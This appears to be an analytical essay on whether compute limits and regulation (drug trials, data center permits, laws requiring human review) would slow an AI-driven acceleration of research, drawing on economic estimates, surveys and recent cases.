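Davidson also thinks there are several separate routes to superintelligence, and only one has to avoid the compute bottleneck. He therefore rejects the premise that AI research is only as strong as its weakest link. Besides the routes of learning from small experiments and designing better ones, he suggests better scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and plan its work) and a "data flywheel", in which models help produce the data that trains their successors.

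This works for routes that are true alternatives, but many improvements in AI are to parts of one process. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. If each part uses half the computing power and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient, the system still needs 50.5% as much computing power as before. Its efficiency roughly doubles and then stalls until someone improves the other part. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can at most double in speed.

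Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to give the largest boosts where checking a result takes little computing power, such as making a finished model run faster, and smaller ones where it takes a lot, such as designing a new type of model. Progress will probably come in spurts. Better scaffolding could produce a large spurt without much experimental compute, but that would not show that the spurt could continue indefinitely.

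### Davidson's odds, and the weight of compute

Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, despite compute bottlenecks, at 10–40%. He calls these numbers very tentative and isn't sure that Epoch would disagree with them. Cunningham and colleagues report an August 2025 survey in which experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of past predictions) estimated the chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster said 8%. Tripling is a much milder change than the explosion Davidson considers, but the survey also set a deadline, which he did not.

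He expects compute to matter little in the early stages, because ρ values of −0.2 and 0 initially give similar results. But when cognitive labor has grown 1,000-fold, progress is already three times as fast with a ρ of 0 as with −0.2, so compute could start to matter somewhat earlier than he suggests. With 100,000 times as much labor, progress is 20 times as fast as at the start if ρ is −0.2 and 316 times as fast if ρ is 0.

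He also says that if ρ is 0, the returns to research look comfortably high enough for an explosion, but that depends on compute's weight in the formula. The usual measure of returns is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and an explosion requires it to be above 1. Tadepalli collects published estimates whose central values lie between 0.8 and 4. These estimates apply when all research inputs grow together. If ρ is 0 and only labor grows, they have to be multiplied by labor's weight, which lowers them.

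Davidson gives labor and compute equal weight, which cuts the range to between 0.4 and 2. But by one estimate, salaries are only about a third of the cost of developing large models. If labor's weight is a third, the range becomes 0.3 to 1.3, and most of it is too low for an explosion. Fixed compute can therefore prevent an explosion even when there is no ceiling on the speed of research. Fixed compute doesn't lower the range if better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments as fast as they reduce the compute needed to run AI researchers, so much of the disagreement depends on how large a useful experiment has to be.

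### What four laboratories bought as compute got cheaper

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The more easily a company can replace researchers with compute, the more compute per researcher it will buy when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. Whitfill and Wu made one estimate for compute itself and another for the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models.

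| Input combined with labor | Estimated σ | Standard error | Standard error allowing for uncertain data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 2.58 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Near-frontier experiments | −0.10 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

Compute and labor are strong substitutes under the first estimate but close to perfect complements under the second, in which case extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without additional large experiments. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the second estimate, −0.10, is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With the larger standard errors, the 95% range for the first estimate is roughly 1.3 to 3.9, while the range for the second extends up to about 0.7, the manufacturing figure.

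The estimates differ because the price of compute fell sharply relative to wages, while the price of a large experiment rose faster than wages as models grew. Over time, companies' spending on compute rose relative to their spending on staff. This looks like switching to a cheaper input if the input is compute, but like paying more for something companies could not do without if the input is large experiments.

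The data are too weak to decide between the two. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and many of the wage figures come from job postings and salary websites. The company headcounts include staff who do no research. The largest gap is in research compute, which Whitfill and Wu set at one-third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

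This assumption especially weakens the second estimate. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of large experiments a company can run never changes, so the data contain no case of a company adjusting to a change in that number. An estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's 2024 compute implies a very different ratio, though it may define research more broadly. If the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, the error would not affect the results, but an error that changed over time could distort both estimates.

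In an earlier version, Whitfill and Wu said that if forced to choose, they would pick the second estimate. They reasoned that if raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer. They also warned that adding a variable to a badly specified model can make it worse.

### Greenblatt's budget test

Replying to Davidson, Greenblatt proposed a simpler test. If compute and labor are strong complements, companies should spend a smaller share of their budgets on compute as chips get cheaper. With σ at 0.7, a tenfold fall in the price of compute relative to wages would halve spending on compute relative to spending on wages. Greenblatt thinks it is very clear that AI companies have not behaved this way. In American business as a whole, by contrast, Jones and Tonetti found that computers' share of income fell as computing became cheaper.

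Greenblatt adds that compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while the number of researchers has grown by only three or four. If compute and researchers were strong complements, one of them should by now be so abundant that adding more would be nearly useless. But companies still pay researchers very high salaries, and researchers keep asking for more compute. Davidson moved further toward a high σ because of this argument.

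But like Whitfill and Wu's first estimate, the test uses raw compute. If researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models, companies have to spend more on compute every year just to run the same number of experiments, so rising spending is what we would expect under strong complementarity. Budgets may also be rising because investors are willing to fund larger models to sell, which has little to do with research.

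Greenblatt has another argument that applies to both versions. He imagines a company with OpenAI's chips, but whose staff think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. He guesses that it would make progress perhaps ten times more slowly. If so, it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of better researchers stopped at exactly OpenAI's level, so researchers who were ten times faster and all as good as OpenAI's best should bring another large gain.

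Davidson calls this probably the best argument against the version based on large experiments, but not a decisive one. A skeptic could say that the slow company would have more chips than its staff could use, whereas real researchers already wait for compute. Greenblatt himself suggests a more plausible model of a ceiling, in which more compute always helps but improving the researchers eventually stops helping. A standard CES formula cannot represent this, because it treats a shortage of either input the same way.

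### Measuring the feedback loop directly

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI is already improving research enough for progress to accelerate without more researchers or compute. This needs no estimate of σ, because a compute bottleneck would show up as a weaker effect of better AI on research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. Progress accelerates by itself if

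return to research × proportional gain in research per index point × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is again the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort, which they estimate at about 1. The 6.5 comes from data on how scores rise with compute, and implies that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Each point would therefore have to make research about 15% more productive.

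They compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower, to see how close AI companies are to the threshold. Studies from early 2025 found no clear gain from AI in engineering work. More recently, Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required about a tenfold gain.

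Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gain, and a wider survey of technical workers by the evaluation group METR found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. The fourfold figure applies only to labor, and research also depends on compute. If labor has a weight of one-third and σ is 1, quadrupling labor productivity speeds up research by only about 59%, or 3% per index point.

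The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on the assumption that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If they become ten times as efficient each year, which is the most recent estimate, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues calculate. They also expect the gain per point to be rising, and an average since early 2025 could be much smaller than the effect of the newest models.

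Anthropic's figures show how quickly AI has taken over research work. The company says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In September, it reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, though its own models made the ratings. These figures measure who does the work, so if experiments are the bottleneck, they could all keep rising without research going much faster.

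Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers, a measure that bears more directly on compute. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Better decisions about what to test could reduce the number of experiments needed, but the win rate doesn't measure by how much.

### Running the AI researchers takes compute too

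Tadepalli leaves the compute used for experiments out of his model and asks whether the compute needed to run AI researchers could by itself stop an explosion. He divides AI research into complementary tasks, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.61. More capable AI can do a larger share of these tasks, and more efficient AI gets more work out of each chip.

An explosion needs both capability and efficiency to keep improving. If capability stalls, the tasks left to people limit research. When AI can do half the tasks, research can be at most about 6 times as productive as with people alone, however many AI researchers there are. When AI can do 90% of them, the limit is about 370 times, because all the human researchers concentrate on the remaining tenth. If efficiency stalls, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the company never gets near that limit.

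In Tadepalli's central estimate, doubling cumulative research effort raises the limit set by human tasks about 11-fold but raises efficiency only 2.1-fold, barely above the doubling that an explosion requires. When he varies the inputs across their plausible ranges, an explosion occurs in 49% of 200,000 simulated cases, and efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80%. He warns that 49% is not a probability. The model leaves out experimental compute, which could also run short. Including it would probably lower the share of explosions, unless better algorithms also reduced the compute that experiments need.

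His estimate of how fast efficiency improves combines four sources that disagree widely. The highest rate is 3.2-fold a year, based on the falling price of running AI models at a fixed level of performance. The lowest is about 9% a year, and counts only the part of the historical gains estimated by Gundlach that did not depend on scale. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the model's uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning σ would remove only 2%. The result for σ has little bearing on the σ in Epoch's objection, because the model's tasks do not include running experiments.

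### Experiments on the value of compute

A company could measure σ by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute. Cunningham and colleagues propose this but note that it would be expensive. They suggest using AI researchers in place of people, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Doubling one input is probably too small a change to show whether σ is below 1, because the results would be much the same either way. The difference becomes obvious only when one input grows perhaps a hundredfold, which is possible for the number of AI researchers but not for the size of human teams.

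New test environments for AI systems that do research make such experiments easier. In *RSIGym* (2026), an AI agent uses a single budget to generate data, train models and evaluate them, and the experimenter can change the budget while keeping everything else the same. *TasteVal* (2026) compares how well AI systems and human experts choose experiments. The AI system gets 40 hours on one advanced chip and decides what to run, while a separate coding agent does the programming. Comparing researchers who choose well with those who choose badly on the same budget could show how much compute good judgment saves.

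Early results on the value of compute are mixed. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compares 312 runs, in groups where the same agent works on the same model, and finds that runs that used more of their compute budget tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.55. The runs that used less than a quarter of the budget all completed their 40 experiments, but with methods that needed less compute. This suggests that saving compute can make experiments less useful. But the extra compute may not have caused the higher scores, because an agent that is doing well may choose to continue.

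In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents made most of their gains early and typically stopped improving after about nine hours. They then used much of their extra compute on debugging, retries and near-repeats of earlier experiments. The agents' ability, rather than the amount of compute, seems to have been the bottleneck. More capable agents might waste less compute, or might reach the point where only more compute would help.

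These tests are tiny compared with the training of a leading model. The hardest question is whether methods that work in small experiments also work at the largest scale. Answering it requires a training run of that size, which very few companies can afford.

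## Rules, consent and the tasks reserved for people

Some bottlenecks exist because people insist on a step. A law may require a trial, a permit or a person's signature, or customers may want a human to do the work. Better engineering does not necessarily remove these bottlenecks. A steelmaker who learns to use half as much coal can start doing so at once, but a company that can predict a drug's effects without a trial still can't sell the drug until a regulator accepts the prediction.

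A company can respond lawfully to such a rule in four ways:

- It can comply faster, for example by preparing a permit application in a day instead of a month.
- It can persuade the authorities to change the rule.
- It can design its product or process so that the rule does not apply.
- It can move to a place with different rules.

Any of these can defeat the rule's purpose. Suppose a city requires fire inspections for buildings of ten stories or more. A developer can avoid the inspection by building nine stories, which also removes some of the fire risk, or by building eleven and registering two of them as mezzanines, which removes none of it. Even fast compliance can defeat the purpose if the inspector signs the form without visiting.

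### How long a drug takes without discovery or paperwork

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States normally has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), through trials on people, that it is safe and effective. Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated in 2010 that a successful drug takes about 13.5 years from the start of the project to launch. Laboratory and animal work takes 5.5 of those years, trials take 6.5, and the application and launch take 1.5. The table splits the trial years further, but this split is a rough assumption because it varies a lot between diseases.

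| Stage | Years now | Discovery and paperwork take no time | Also no animal tests, and recruitment takes half as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and laboratory work | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Animal tests | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Setting up trials and analyzing results | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Recruiting patients | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Treating patients and following them up | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Review and launch | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
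| Total | 13.5 | 6.5 | 4.25 |

If discovery and paperwork were instant, a drug would therefore reach patients about twice as fast. If everything except follow-up took no time, it would arrive 4.5 times as fast. Counting FDA review as paperwork is generous, since FDA staff reanalyze the data and sometimes find that a company's conclusions don't hold.

A long wait for each drug doesn't have to limit how many drugs arrive per year. If companies start twice as many projects, twice as many drugs will eventually come through, as long as there are enough patients and money for the trials. Patients and money are the scarcer inputs, and most of both go to drugs that fail. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. If AI chose candidates well enough to make that two in ten, trials with the same number of patients would yield twice as many drugs. AI would then have routed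 around part of the bottleneck without any change to the rules.

There is little sign so far that AI-discovered drugs are more likely than others to work. Jayatunga and colleagues found in 2024 that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety. That is better than usual. But only four of ten had passed the second phase, the first serious test of whether a drug works. That is close to the usual rate, though ten drugs are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

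### What Operation Warp Speed sped up

Operation Warp Speed, the American government's Covid-19 vaccine program, removed nearly every delay that money and official goodwill could. The table follows Moderna's vaccine from the publication of the virus's genome on January 11, 2020, to its emergency authorization on December 18.

| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 2 |
| Making it and preparing the first trial | 63 |
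| Early trials | 133 |
| Final trial | 126 |
| FDA review | 18 |
| Total | 342 |

An AI system that designed Moderna's vaccine instantly would have saved two days. Most of the speed came from funding and scheduling. The government spent more than $10 billion in 2020, much of it on manufacturing vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. Companies overlapped steps normally done in sequence, and the FDA put the applications ahead of its other work. These measures helped companies meet the rules faster without loosening them, and Moderna still tested its vaccine on about 30,000 people. The government also relaxed the rules somewhat. Emergency authorization required a median of only two months of follow-up after the last dose, while the full approval Moderna received in 2022 rested on longer follow-up.

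The virus itself also made the trial short. A vaccine trial has to run until enough people fall ill to compare the two groups, so roughly

months needed = cases needed / (people in the placebo group × monthly infection rate)

A vaccine trial that needs 150 cases and has 15,000 people on placebo takes one month if 1% of them fall ill each month, and ten months if 0.1% do. Covid-19 was spreading fast in the autumn of 2020, and Moderna had 196 cases to analyze by late November. A company testing an Alzheimer's drug could have the same money and cooperative regulator and still wait far longer, because the disease progresses over years.

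### Measuring something sooner

Researchers can shorten follow-up with a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. In HIV trials, the amount of virus in the blood predicts survival well, so researchers don't have to wait to compare death rates. Since 1992, the FDA has granted accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases based on such evidence, and it usually requires the company to confirm the benefit later.

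A bad surrogate can defeat the purpose of a trial. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress them, but in a later trial that counted deaths, 63 of 755 patients on two of the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. In 2024, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. Only 20 had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials after more than five years.

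AI could search medical records for better surrogate endpoints, but to trust one, researchers need trials that recorded both the surrogate and the final outcome. Those data already exist for diseases with many completed trials, but for a new kind of treatment, researchers have to wait for the final outcome at least once.

Regulators have been more willing to give up animal tests. Congress removed the legal requirement for them in December 2022. In April 2025, the FDA announced that it would phase them out for antibody drugs and some others, in favor of computer models of toxicity and tests on human cells. It aims to make animal studies the exception within three to five years. In December 2025, it proposed dropping or shortening six-month toxicity tests on monkeys for certain antibodies. This would spare many animals and save companies money, but it would save less than six months, because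 companies often run long animal studies alongside early human trials.

The FDA is also working out when to trust a model's output. Under its draft guidance of January 2025, a company that submits evidence from an AI model has to specify the question the model is used to answer. It also needs more proof the more the model influences the decision and the more harm a mistake could do. In January 2026, the FDA and its European counterpart published ten shared principles for using AI in drug development. Companies can use these routes to replace some supporting studies, but the main evidence that a new drug works still comes from treating people and waiting for the results.

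### Electricity for data centers

Data centers depend on permission too, because a grid operator has to agree to connect them. By August 2026, requests to connect to the main Texas grid had reached 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centers, according to Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026). That is about five times the highest demand the grid has ever met. Many of these projects will probably never be built, since developers often apply in several places at once. The grid operator, ERCOT, had tried to reduce the number of requests by asking large projects for financial security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a one-gigawatt data center.

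On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott paused approvals for new data centers until ERCOT had audited them. ERCOT said it could stop only grid connections of 75 megawatts or more, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026). The pause did not cover smaller data centers, those outside ERCOT's territory, or those that built their own power plants. A day later, Mondaq's legal note *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) suggested that developers in a hurry consider ways to start operating without ERCOT.

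That exemption lasted seven weeks. On September 21, Abbott ordered the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to any data center project. According to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Orders TCEQ to Pause All Permit Issuance* (2026), the order covered even sites with no grid connection, whose developers may have expected to avoid the delay. A site that generates its own power by burning gas still needs an air permit. Unlike the laws of physics, a government's rules can change in response when a company finds a way around a bottleneck.

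The agency did not apply the order consistently. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) describes 35 permitting actions that two watchdog groups identified in the following weeks. The agency said it suspended those permits. It then shut down its automated filing system and made applicants submit physical documents for staff to review, so software that could complete an application in seconds would have helped them very little.

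Companies also tried compliance and persuasion. HPPR's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reports that 93% of 465 projects answered ERCOT's questions about their effects on nearby communities. The law firm Holland & Knight set up a trade association to represent the industry, according to its *Data Center Industry Responds In Wake Of Texas' Dynamic Regulatory Changes* (2026). On November 3, Abbott lost reelection to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws. The agency resumed issuing permits later that month, before ERCOT had published its findings. The permit pause lasted about eight weeks, a short time compared with building a data center, but developers can't plan around a rule that may change again within months.

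### Turbines on trailers

A data center that uses gas power to avoid waiting for a grid connection may have to wait for turbines instead. GE Vernova, one of the largest makers, expects to have at least 130 gigawatts of gas equipment under contract by the end of 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Stromhunger* (2026), and customers have reserved part of its capacity years ahead. That is more than five years of production at the 24 gigawatts a year the company plans to reach by 2028. Developers can often get smaller turbines, gas engines or fuel cells sooner.

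Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, chose turbines mounted on trailers to power its Memphis data center. They stand about a mile away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, so Mississippi's regulator decides on their permits. In 2025 it told the company that the turbines needed no air permits because they were "temporary" and "mobile". This exemption lasts up to 12 months. Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reports that the regulator recently gave some of the temporary turbines, which by then numbered 69, another five months because the permanent, permitted ones were late.

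The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued under the Clean Air Act in April 2026. On October 30, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case and held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's rules, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). She has not yet decided whether to order the company to stop running them. The company said in August that it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger permitted plant, but that could take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026).

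Even if the company loses the case, it may have gained what it wanted, because the first turbines had been in place for more than ten months when the judge ruled. Avoiding the permit did undermine the rule's purpose, because regulators use air permits to require pollution controls before a plant starts up, and a turbine on a trailer pollutes as much as the same turbine on a concrete base. A data center that ran on solar panels and batteries would avoid both the permit and the pollution.

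### Decisions that a person has to make

Some laws reserve a task for people. California's No Robo Bosses Act, which was signed on September 30, 2026 and takes effect in July 2027, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate the result, using the underlying data or other evidence such as personnel files or witness interviews. The employer can't use a result that the person can't corroborate. But National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) notes that the law does not define "primarily". An employer might therefore describe the AI's score as one factor among several and skip the formal check.

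This law will hardly limit anyone's output. A company that disciplines 1,000 people a year and spends an hour checking each case needs about half of one employee's time. A task reserved for people limits output more when every unit of output requires it. Another new California law bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*. Suppose a doctor needs 15 minutes to assess a patient alone and five minutes to check an AI's assessment properly. With the AI, she can see three times as many patients, but improving the AI won't let her see more unless the check gets shorter.

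Human review can take less time simply because reviewers stop checking. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestions were right, even the least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When the suggestions were wrong, their accuracy fell to about 20%, while the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. A hospital that relied on such reviews would obey the law but lose much of the protection the law was meant to give.

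Companies may keep human review without any such law, because they are liable for mistakes. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. Suppose an AI makes a serious mistake in one case out of 1,000 and each mistake costs $1 million, for an expected cost of $1,000 per case. A human check that catches half the mistakes saves $500 per case, so it is worth keeping if it costs $200. If the AI's error rate falls to one in 10,000, the same check saves only $50 and the company will drop it. Better engineering can therefore remove reviews that exist because of liability, whereas a legal requirement stays in force however good the AI becomes. Companies could be slower to drop their reviews if courts and insurers treated an AI's mistakes more harshly than a person's.

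Preferences for people are harder to predict. Computers have played chess better than the world champion since 1997, but audiences still follow human players because they want to watch people compete, which no automated process can supply. Other preferences for people turn out to be weak. In the spring of 2025, the price-comparison company Obi found that the average ride in one of Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco cost $20.43, compared with $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft. Many passengers evidently didn't mind the absence of a driver, and some may have paid more to ride without one.

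### Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits

The best-known argument that institutions will set the pace is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish new AI methods from the products that companies build from them and from people's adoption of those products. Methods can improve very quickly, but they affect the economy only through products and adoption, which each have their own speed limits. They expect the transformation to take decades.

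Safety is one of those limits. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about people, such as assessing criminal or insurance risk. Most still relied on simple, decades-old methods, partly because it is hard to know in advance how a complex model will fail. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses doctors had already made.

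Learning from the real world is another bottleneck. A program can teach itself chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers had to show that each version was reasonably safe before putting more cars on the road. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays in research that requires experiments on people or organizations, from drug testing to economic policy. They doubt that societies will allow such experiments to multiply quickly, and they think societies should not allow it.

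They also cite slow adoption outside risky fields. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. That evidence is now dated, because programmers at some companies have since handed most of their code-writing to AI, within about a year. But programming has few legal barriers to new tools, and its mistakes are often easy to reverse, so this rapid change is compatible with slow change in medicine or aviation.

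*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a LessWrong reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that adoption in safety-critical work is slow but argues that they understate AI's impact, because AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. This objection is about the size of AI's effects, so it leaves their argument about speed mostly intact.

### Competition between firms and states

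Narayanan and Kapoor accept that competing firms often cut corners on safety, as steamboat operators, mining companies and meatpackers did when other people bore much of the harm. They argue that in each case the corner-cutting ended when regulation made companies pay for the harm. They think self-driving cars fit this pattern too, since the cautious Waymo leads the industry, while Cruise lost its license to operate and Uber sold its self-driving unit.

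Companies can also avoid one state's rules by moving to another, as Uber did with its self-driving test cars. In December 2016, California revoked the cars' registration because Uber had refused to apply for a permit. Uber moved them to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them. In March 2018, one of the cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, and the same governor suspended Uber's tests within days. Moving let Uber avoid the permit for 15 months, until the harm that the permit was supposed to prevent led Arizona to impose its own limit.

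With credit cards, the limit never came back. American states used to cap the interest lenders could charge. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled that a national bank could charge customers anywhere in the country the rate its home state allowed. South Dakota removed its cap in 1980, Citibank moved its card business there the next year, and Delaware soon passed a similar law. Other states kept their caps but could no longer enforce them against those banks.

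How easily a company can escape a rule depends largely on where the rule applies. A state can lose a business if its rule applies where the company does the work and the company can sell the result everywhere, as with credit cards. The same is true of data centers, because users elsewhere can buy the computing. A rule that applies where the customer or worker lives is much harder to escape. A drug company can start an early trial in Australia with an ethics committee's approval and only a notification to the national regulator, but it needs the FDA's approval to sell the drug to Americans. California's firing law protects workers in California wherever their employer is based.

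Companies can still press for changes to rules they can't escape. California's firing law is much narrower than the bill Newsom vetoed in 2025, as National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) explains. The vetoed bill would also have covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors. Yet rival places can tighten their rules at the same time. While Texas paused its approvals in September 2026, the board of Loudoun County in Virginia, home to the world's largest cluster of data centers, voted to pause new applications too.

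Narayanan and Kapoor see less reason for a race between countries to relax safety rules, because a country that adopts AI carelessly suffers most of the accidents itself. They compare AI with nuclear power, where no arms race developed and local fears held the industry back in many countries. They concede that a government in a great-power conflict might accept harm at home to help its AI industry win, but they saw no sign of this when they wrote. Their analysis excludes military AI.

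The Southaven lawsuit blurs that boundary. In June 2026, the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the turbines' output matters to national security because the Pentagon uses xAI's models. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reports that the department called such suits "overly burdensome regulation". The department was treating a civilian pollution rule as a military matter, although the people breathing the exhaust live in Mississippi and Tennessee. The judge let the department join the case but refused to dismiss it. Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* reports that she wrote that the national security concerns were not relevant. She was applying the Clean Air Act as it stands, and Congress could exempt such plants if it agreed with the department.
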